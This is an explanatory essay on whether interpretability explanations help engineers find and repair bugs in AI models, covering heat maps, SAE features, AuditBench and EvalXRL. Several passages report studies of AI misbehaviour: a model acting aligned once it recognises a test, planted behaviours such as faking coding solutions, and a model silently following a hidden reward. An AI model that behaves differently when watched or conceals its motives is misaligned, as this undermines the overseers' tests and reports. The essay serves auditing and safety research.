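In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw highlights on the words that mattered to a model, and others saw highlights on random words. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the results in *Explanations are a Means to an End* and estimated that the real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and the random ones by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap (7 to 13 and 3 to 10), so the real highlights may have had little or no advantage. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully.

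The description "the text opens with Russian" was also false, but it helped Anthropic's team form the right idea about the training data. The team then checked the data, so a misleading description would only have wasted time.

Faithfulness matters more when an engineer changes whatever the explanation identifies without checking it another way. Lee and colleagues describe how this could go wrong in a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has a masculine and a feminine form. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for these sentences might represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model may be using the masculine form because of the profession, which is a bias to remove, but if it represents "male", removing it could harm correct translations of sentences about men. The engineer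 would need sentences about female doctors, or men in other jobs, to tell which it represents.

### What an explanation is worth

Guo and colleagues measure an explanation by how much it can improve a decision. They describe the decision with four things:

- the state, which is the unknown fact that matters, such as whether a model is faulty
- the actions, such as approving or rejecting the model
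- the signal, which is what the decision-maker sees
- the score for each combination of action and state

They also need to know how often each signal occurs with each state. The value of the signal is then

value = (best expected score with the signal) − (best expected score without it)

In symbols, if *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score for action *a* in state *s*, and *v* is what the decision-maker sees,

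value = E*ᵥ*[max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*]] − max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

E means the average and max*ₐ* means choosing the best action. The signal lets the decision-maker choose a different action for each *v* rather than one for all cases.

Suppose an engineer has to approve or reject 100 models, 20 of which are faulty, and scores one point for each correct decision. Approving them all scores 80. An explanation that flags suspicious models may or may not improve on this:

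| Explanation | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Score if the engineer rejects all flagged models | Best possible score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of faults, with 10% false alarms | 18 | 8 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Catches 90% of faults, with 40% false alarms | 18 | 32 | 66 | 80 | 0 |

In the second row, 32 of the 50 flagged models are sound, so approving a flagged model is still the best choice. The explanation does not help an engineer who knows this. An engineer who trusts the flags and rejects all 50 makes 14 more mistakes than one who approves every model.

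An explanation's value also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose the penalty is five points for approving a faulty model and one point for rejecting a sound one. Without an explanation, the engineer gets the lowest penalty, 80 points, by rejecting everything. With the explanation that has 40% false alarms, the engineer can reject only the flagged models. The penalty is then 32 points for the sound models rejected and 10 for the two faulty ones missed, or 42 in total, so the explanation now reduces the penalty by 38 points. A hospital and a film website could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a heat map is worth using.

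For debugging, Guo and colleagues treat the repaired model as the action and its accuracy on new data as the score. Few user studies define the decision this clearly. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman complains that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Participants in the dog-breed study rated how ready a model was for customers, so it is hard to say how far their median rating of 3 was from the best possible answer.

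### Why an ideal reasoner would not need a heat map

Guo and colleagues prove that some explanations are worth nothing to an ideal reasoner:

best score with inputs, predictions and explanation = best score with inputs and predictions

The proof assumes that a fixed procedure produces the explanation from the inputs and predictions. An ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and predictions could work out the explanation, so seeing it adds no information.

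This assumption suits a doctor using a fixed model better than an engineer looking for a bug. The engineer is unsure about the model itself. Gradients and SAE features depend on the model's weights, which cannot be determined from a few inputs and predictions, and influence functions also depend on the training data. Such explanations can add information, which is consistent with the limit Zhong and colleagues derived for Pando. Someone with the weights and the training data would in principle have that information too, but no human could work it all out.

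Guo and colleagues describe three ways in which real decision-makers fall short of the ideal, and explanations can help with each to a different extent:

- Some cannot extract all the relevant information from what they see. Nobody can carefully read 378,000 pairs of responses, but an engineer can read the top of a ranked list.
- Others have the right information but choose badly. An explanation may help them judge whether to trust a particular prediction.
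- Others do not know how the evidence relates to the answer. Someone who doesn't know that a hospital tag is irrelevant to a child's age will not see a problem when a heat map highlights it. An explanation helps this person only if it directly indicates the answer.

### How much of the value people use

Comparing people's actual scores with the best score the explanation allows shows whether the problem is the explanation or how people use it. In the bus and train study, an ideal user of the oracle heat maps would have scored 100%. People without explanations scored 67.8%, leaving 32.2 percentage points to gain. People with the oracle maps scored 7.8 points higher, roughly a quarter of the possible gain, although the groups were small.

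Guo and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A third model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human auditor and had to judge whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. An ideal reasoner could get nearly all the available benefit from the three most important SAE features, but three features raised Qwen's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five raised it by 4. The agents in AuditBench also did not make full use of their tools.

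Sometimes explanations have little room to improve people's judgements. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people had not already used. Guo and colleagues suggest testing people without explanations first, which could have predicted this result.

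### The case for judging explanations by their use

Researchers disagree about how to make explanations more useful. Orgad and colleagues want to judge interpretability research by the actions it makes possible, counting only decisions that people would not have made without the explanation. By that standard, the persona feature in GPT-4o was of little use for the repair with 120 good examples, because that repair did not depend on the feature.

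One argument for this approach is that acting on an explanation also tests it. If a supposed cause is an artefact of the analysis, a repair based on it will probably fail. Orgad and colleagues also argue that researchers have little incentive to run such tests, because they can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

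However, ROME shows that a successful action does not always confirm the explanation behind it. Edits worked in layers where causal tracing had found little, so researchers also need to try the same action without following the explanation. Whether interpretability deserves credit for ROME depends partly on how the field is defined. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that a definition that excludes the improvement step is too narrow.

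In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) defends research that has no immediate use. His example is Galileo, who built telescopes with the fine glass that Venetian craftsmen had learned to make for spectacles. Galileo then used them to look at the sky, though this had no practical purpose at the time, and discovered Jupiter's moons. When a reader pointed out that Galileo was working on major scientific questions and was not just idly curious, Bau agreed and revised the story.

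Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research is valuable, and one of their examples supports Bau. Research in 2021 described part of a language model as a memory that matches keys to values, without recommending any action. ROME later used this idea to edit facts. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to keep track of practical uses without demanding them from every paper. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the field should work without a use in mind, and none of the cases can settle it.

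### The case for settling foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues also want explanations that people can act on, but they think researchers have been inventing methods before agreeing on what an explanation should do. They had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 77% proposed new methods, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a user study. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

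Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanations, about half of them for debugging. Respondents used 16 methods within feature attribution alone. They chose methods for ease of use (53%) more often than for rigorous supporting research (29%), and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 76% said explanations had helped at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. People can also be wrong about whether explanations help them, as the study of matching papers to reviewers showed.

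The heat-map experiments show why definitions matter. VarGrad was very good at finding the background bug when judged against one target and very bad when judged against another, so whether it worked depends on which target is right. If researchers had agreed earlier on how to test for false alarms, they might also have learned sooner that heat maps highlight features a network does not use.

A common objection to focusing on foundations is that deep learning made progress before anyone had a good theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy improving, whereas explanation research has no such measure. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that became computer vision's shared measure of progress. Another objection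 is that existing methods may be too flawed to build a theory on. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that by foundations they mean goals and tests for future methods, as well as theorems about current ones.

Their reply about accuracy is less convincing for debugging, because engineers can measure directly whether a repair worked. Xiao and Aranguri did not need to define an explanation to show that changing the training data reduced OLMo's harmful answers. Definitions matter more when researchers stop at a diagnosis and have no repaired model to test.

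### The case for using whatever works

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends choosing a concrete task that is a proxy for a larger goal, such as making future AI systems safe. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complicated methods only if these fail.

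In the main example, Anthropic's existing misalignment tests had stopped working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in them, but it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, about 8% of its behaviour was misaligned. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. Google DeepMind notes that side effects of the steering are hard to rule out in such experiments.

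The team also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 on them, often measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations, and learned little about what they were good for. It learned more by testing them on tasks. SAEs did worse than linear probes and did poorly at unlearning, but they were useful for discovering unexpected things inside models.

Several language-model cases support starting with simple methods. Generated prompts helped the AuditBench agent more than most tools that read the model's internals, and a language model that read the training examples found nearly all the bad financial advice.

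Hullman objects that neither Google DeepMind nor Orgad and colleagues define a "concrete task" precisely enough. If a method does badly, researchers need to know whether the method failed or the task left little room to improve. RelP's small gain on Pando, for example, is hard to judge without knowing how high a perfect reasoner could have scored.

A proxy can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would do well on a benchmark full of these but miss real deception. The team advises researchers to check regularly for ways their proxy might fail. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pragmatic approach but asks how researchers would know a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal.

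AuditBench shows how this might happen, since tools that did well on the easier models gave little or no help with the hardest ones. Testing on several kinds of model can reveal this problem, but only if researchers include the right kinds.

### Does scoring results discourage understanding?

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the attempt to understand neural networks fully. It compares simpler methods to print statements, which each reveal a little about what a program is doing, whereas a debugger can reveal several of the programmer's wrong assumptions at once. The essay also warns that people who fix software by changing settings until it works cannot tell when the fix will fail.

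Two of the repairs support that warning. Training on good health advice seemed to repair GPT-4o but left traces of the bug, and mentions of goblins became more common again after OpenAI removed ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. But OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions and did not report using the model's internals to do so, which suggests that an engineer can understand a bug without understanding the whole network.

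One reader of the essay replied that full understanding is probably impossible because a model contains too much detail for any person to take in. The essay acknowledges that current methods score zero on the strictest tests of understanding, but it cites progress on small models, where researchers have explained some behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. However, the researchers had to train new models to be easier to understand, and engineers usually have to debug existing ones.

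In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that judging research by results will drive out understanding, even if researchers say they want both. Studying a model's internals takes more work than the simple methods it competes with, and projects that teach us something about the model without improving a measured result do not survive. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit to one aim or the other, and gives natural language autoencoders (NLAs) as an example of a method that may achieve neither. An NLA's description of an activation may be false, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to it.

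The language investigation is some evidence against this view of NLAs, since their descriptions helped produce a hypothesis that the training data supported. Google DeepMind suggests a way to score understanding directly, by asking researchers to predict what will happen when they change a prompt or a model's activations, then checking the prediction. For example, if refusals depend on one direction in the activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

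Karvonen and colleagues ran this kind of test with changes to prompts, and NLAs did not improve an AI agent's predictions.

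## What an explanation must contain to support a repair

Explanations have helped most with repairs when they identified something an engineer could change. But the engineer also needs to know when the model fails and whether the suspected cause is correct. The cases suggest six things an explanation should contain, although none of the studies tested all six together.

### What the cases had and lacked

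An explanation should describe the conditions under which the model fails, so that the engineer can reproduce the failure. In AuditBench, user sampling revealed these conditions for the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, because the messages it produced showed the agent which users to imitate. The SAE feature for programming competitions did not reveal them for the model that faked its solutions to coding problems, because that model faked solutions only when the problems were impossible. Agents can also misinterpret a clear description of the conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in which the model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

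The explanation should also trace the failure to something the engineer can change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues linked Claude's Russian replies to translated prompts with untranslated answers, which an engineer can correct or delete. Their account of why Claude ignored a rigged tool's answer is probably accurate, but an engineer cannot learn from it which training examples or instructions to change.

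If an explanation predicts what a change will do, the engineer can test the supposed cause. In another of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, Claude's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations did. If the reward was the cause, steering Claude towards a description in which even numbers earn a penalty should produce more odd answers. This steering did produce more odd answers, and it worked better than steering in a random direction.

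Participants in the bird study were not asked to make predictions. Doing so might have led them to notice that a separate class for female grosbeaks would have no training photographs.

Most failures have several plausible causes, so an explanation needs evidence against the alternatives. It also needs to state the method's false-alarm rate, which is how often the method flags something the model does not use. Suppose an engineer checks 20 cues, only one of which the model uses, with a method that wrongly flags 10% of unused cues. Even if the method flags the real cue, it will also flag about two others.

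Rane and colleagues tested whether ICON raised false alarms on a skin-cancer classifier that could not have learned to rely on the artefact. Heat maps normally come without such a check. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues compared Gradient maps of dog photographs with an ideal map that highlighted only a planted tag. Maps from a model that relied on the tag scored 0.71 for similarity to the ideal map, while those from a normal model that ignored the tag scored higher, at 0.76.

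Information about side effects helps an engineer decide whether a repair is worth trying. For example, an engineer who keeps OpenAI's "helpful assistant" feature turned up would know from OpenAI's description of it to check the model's fiction. The crowd workers who judged the features of the abusive-language detector had no comparable information, and their choices made the detector more biased.

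The explanation should also include a test that the repair could fail. Sheshadri and colleagues ran such a test after correcting the data that led their models to invent user messages, but Anthropic has not published one for Claude's replies in the wrong language.

Some repairs worked even though the engineers lacked one or more of the six elements. Agia and colleagues improved their book-pulling robot without identifying the background as the problem, and about 120 correct examples nearly eliminated misaligned answers from a version of GPT-4o. If a repair takes little effort and is easy to test, an engineer may reasonably try it first and look for the cause only if it fails.

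### The snow bug explained in full

Suppose the wolf classifier has again labelled a husky on snow as a wolf. The table compares a heat map of that photograph with an explanation that contains all six things. The numbers are invented.

| What the engineer needs | Heat map | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the model fails | It failed on this photograph. | It labels 82% of huskies on snow as wolves, but only 3% of huskies on grass. |
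| What to change | The snow is highlighted. | In the training data, 960 of 1,000 wolves stand on snow and 970 of 1,000 huskies on grass or earth. Add 300 huskies on snow or pale sand and 300 wolves on grass, then retrain. |
| What the change should do | – | Errors on huskies on snow should fall from 82% to below 10%. |
| Evidence against other causes | The map might look the same if brightness were the cause. | Pasting 200 correctly labelled huskies onto snow changes 150 answers to "wolf". Pale sand changes 120, and a different patch of grass changes 6. |
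| Likely side effects | – | The model may miss some wolves on snow, because snow will no longer be such a strong clue. It now finds 98% of them. |
| How to test the repair | – | Use new photographs of both animals on snow, sand and grass. Also retrain a copy with 600 extra photographs of the usual kind, to see whether more data alone would have helped. |

The sand result changes the repair because it shows that the model responds to pale ground in general. An engineer who added only training images of huskies on snow might leave the model failing on beaches. Pasting a husky onto grass, a harmless background, changes the model's answer only 3% of the time, which gives a rough false-alarm rate for the test.

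Almost nothing in the right-hand column comes from an explanation method. The engineer would get it by counting training photographs and testing the model on new or edited ones. The heat map helps by drawing the engineer's attention to the background, which nearly half of the students in the husky experiment had thought of without one. It might save much more time when the cue is less obvious, such as a hospital tag.

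### Nine broken agents

The most direct way to test an explanation is to see whether it leads to a better repair than the same engineer would have made without it. Rachum and colleagues plan to do this with EvalXRL, their benchmark for agents that learn by trial and reward. XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning. They propose nine planted bugs in three tasks:

| Task | Planted bugs |
|---|---|
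| Collecting treasure on a 6 × 6 grid (large treasure 10 points, small treasure 1, pits −5) | Capped rewards that hide the difference between large and small treasure; a penalty for every step; too little weight on future rewards; a large treasure worth only 1.5 |
| Cooling a data centre | Training on summer weather for use in winter; a sensor that reads 5°C too high; a reward that the agent can exploit by swinging the settings back and forth |
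| Controlling traffic lights | Training at quiet times for use in rush hour; a reward that the agent can exploit by switching the lights back and forth, which lengthens the queues |

The bug that gives future rewards too little weight changes a number called the discount factor, *γ*, from 0.99 to 0.3. The agent values a reward that is *t* steps away at

value now = reward × *γ*ᵗ

With *γ* = 0.99, a large treasure four steps away is worth 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 9.6, and a small one next to the agent is worth 0.99. With *γ* = 0.3, the large treasure is worth 0.08 and the small one 0.3, so the agent goes for the small one.

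All four treasure bugs can make the agent settle for small treasures, so a video of its behaviour would show the symptom but not which line of code to change. An explanation that breaks the agent's expected reward down by source might do better, for example by revealing the penalty for each step.

An AI coding agent, the coder, does the repairs. It can read the source code, run experiments and retrain the broken agent. It can also use the explanation method repeatedly, changing the settings as it forms new ideas about the bug. The scoring program runs separately, where the coder cannot alter it. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six attempts for each combination of bug and method.

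They compare each method with a no-method control and with the oracle description of the bug. The repair score is again the share of the lost performance that the coder restores. Suppose the healthy agent earns 100 points and the broken one 40. With an explanation method, the coder gets it back to 85, which scores (85 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.75. Without one, it reaches 70 and scores 0.5. The method's lift, which is its main result in the benchmark, is the difference of 0.25. The other two rows in this table are also invented:

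| What the coder has | Points after repair | Repair score | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 0.50 | – |
| Explanation method | 85 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Misleading explanation method | 25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Description of the bug (oracle) | 94 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In this example, the useful method achieves a little over 60% of the oracle's improvement. The misleading method leaves the agent worse than before the repair, which would give a score of −0.25, but the benchmark raises negative scores to zero. A method that damages the agent would therefore get the same score as one that leaves its performance unchanged. Rachum and colleagues also report the original score, and use it to test their prediction that some methods do harm.

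The study's design has been published but its results have not, so it is not yet known whether any method beats the no-method control. Related work suggests such repairs are possible. The paper cites LEGIBLE, a 2025 system that raised a simulated driver's total reward by up to 273% without retraining it, though the LEGIBLE study did not compare explanation methods.

A high repair score would not prove that the coder had understood the bug. The coder might find a change that raises the reward for some other reason, or recognise a common bug from its training data. The no-method control helps with both problems, because the coder could do the same things in that condition. The score could also miss side effects. For example, a benchmark that tested the cooling agent only in winter would not reveal that a repair had made the agent fail in summer.

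Results will also depend on how the researchers present each method. The coder receives each method as a package of papers, code and examples, and a better-written package could raise the score without any change to the method. Rachum and colleagues plan to publish the packages and let the inventors of each method submit their own.

### The ship that never moved

Explanations have helped people notice and diagnose a planted bug in a reinforcement learning agent. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play the video game *Space Invaders*, but hid part of the screen so that one agent could not see its own ship. The two agents scored about equally well, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play.

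The explanations were counterfactual images, each showing a small change to the game screen that would make the agent choose a different action, such as moving right instead of left. The ship's position did not affect what the flawed agent did, so the changes for that agent never moved the ship. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) gives examples from two methods of generating such images. In these examples, neither method moved the ship for the flawed agent, although both sometimes did for a normal one.

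Thirty people without machine-learning expertise watched both agents play and said which one they thought was faulty. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. The number who chose correctly rose from 17 (57%) to 27 (90%). Nobody identified the exact flaw before seeing the explanations, but 60% did afterwards.

Another 30 people saw real screens from the game instead of generated ones. For each original screen, the team searched 25 million stored screens for a similar situation in which the agent had acted differently. Correct choices fell from 19 to 14, which was not a statistically significant decrease. A second look at the agents therefore doesn't explain the first group's improvement. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways, and in one example the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. The generated images looked less authentic but changed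 fewer things, so they were more useful for ruling out other causes.

The participants had a lot of help. They knew that one of the two agents was faulty, they chose the flaw from a list of four objects, and a chart summarised their own answers about what each agent paid attention to. They did not have to repair the faulty agent, although the diagnosis would have led an engineer to the hidden part of the screen.

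A later study, *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), had a much less encouraging result. It explained crashes by a simulated car by searching for a small change to the car's last few actions that would have prevented the crash. The method then checks that change in the simulator, including when other drivers behave differently, so the explanation contains a tested prediction.

Sixty non-experts studied ten crashes. Half saw the alternative actions, and half saw only which action had to change. Both groups then looked at nine new crashes without explanations.

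| Explanation during training | Found the action to change | Found a correction that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative actions | 42.6% | 17.0% |
| Only which action to change | 42.2% | 18.5% |

The alternative actions made no significant difference to people's answers, but people who saw them felt more confident and found the explanations more useful. Each explanation covered one crash, not the general conditions in which the car crashes. It also identified what the car should have done, but not what to change in its training. These gaps may be why a correct prediction did not help, though Gajcin and Dusparic suspect the task was too complex for people without expertise.

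### Can AI agents stand in for engineers?

EvalXRL uses an AI coder because testing with people would be far slower and more expensive. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that does not help an AI coder is unlikely to help a person, because the AI reads explanations quite literally. They do not assume that a method that helps the AI will also help a person, and they see the benchmark as a way to filter out unhelpful methods before testing the rest on people.

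Rachum and colleagues' argument is weaker for pictures. Olson and colleagues' participants could see that the ship stayed still from one image to the next, but an AI coder might miss this. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that language models read structured text differently from how people read charts and images. They suggest checking the AI's verdicts against those of about 12 people with software experience.

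Experiments that replaced people with AI models have had mixed results. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models rated the accuracy of political headlines under the same conditions as people. Some reproduced the direction of the effects seen in people, but others exaggerated or distorted their size. If the same is true of debugging, we might infer from a lift of 0.25 for an AI coder that a method helps engineers, but not how much.

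*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 AI agents used different versions of Amazon's website. The agents responded to design changes in the same direction as people did, but differed in how they explored the site and how efficiently they used it. Such differences could matter a lot in debugging, where much of the work is deciding what to look at next.

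*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether 14 AI models rank explanations in the same order as people did in five user studies. Earlier evidence that AI models could reproduce the conclusions of such research came from a single study. Ranking explanations, though, is a much smaller task than using one to find a bug, write a fix and retrain an agent.

EvalXRL's results would apply more directly to a team that already uses AI agents for debugging, as OpenAI did with Codex when tracing the goblins. Such a team might prefer a method that produces clear text over one that produces pictures, even if its engineers find the pictures easier to use.

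### Are planted bugs too easy to find?

Some planted bugs leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 language models that narrow fine-tuning had given an unusual property, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. It compared each model's activations with those from before fine-tuning, using the first five tokens of ordinary web text unrelated to the planted property. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For the cake model, converting this difference into likely words produced "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write about baking in answer to unrelated requests.

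An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good as one that could only question the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces appear because all the training examples share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the intended property less well.

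A tool that does well on such models may therefore do worse on a bug that arises during broad training. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this concern about AuditBench, whose models also learned their behaviour from narrow fine-tuning. It would also apply to the later version of EvalXRL that Rachum and colleagues suggest for language models, which would use similar planted bugs. If planted bugs are easier to find from a model's internals, AuditBench should have favoured the tools that read those internals, so their poor results are stronger evidence against them. However, those tools did not compare activations before and after fine-tuning, so the traces it left may not have helped them much.

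Researchers can make planted bugs more realistic by copying programmers' real mistakes. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses DeepCrime, a program that plants bugs based on an analysis of real ones. The study chose 25 of its 850 broken models. For models that predict numbers, it kept only bugs that raised the loss to between 1.5 and 5 times its normal level, which excludes trivial and very obvious bugs. *muPRL* (2024) does something similar for reinforcement learning. It focuses on mistakes in using reliable, ready-made algorithms, whereas an earlier catalogue covered mistakes in writing the algorithms from scratch.

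Planted bugs that copy real mistakes may still be unrealistic. Ahmed (2025) points out in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* that a real failure can combine several mistakes, while planted bugs often involve a single change. Debugging methods developed on unrealistic bugs could mislead engineers who use them on real ones.

EvalXRL's bugs draw on a catalogue of real mistakes, but Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that the set omits common problems such as data preparation errors and software version mismatches. Several of the natural bugs in language models came from faulty training records, including OLMo 2's apparently reversed labels and the invented user messages in AuditBench, but none of EvalXRL's nine bugs did.

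Natural bugs with a confirmed cause could fill this gap. OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests would be a good candidate, because Ai2 has published the model and its preference data, and Xiao and Aranguri have shown that changing the data reduces the problem. Researchers could give some engineers and AI agents an explanation method and others only ordinary search tools, then compare the models each group retrained on harmful requests, harmless requests and mathematics. The participants would need to be ones that had not read about the bug.
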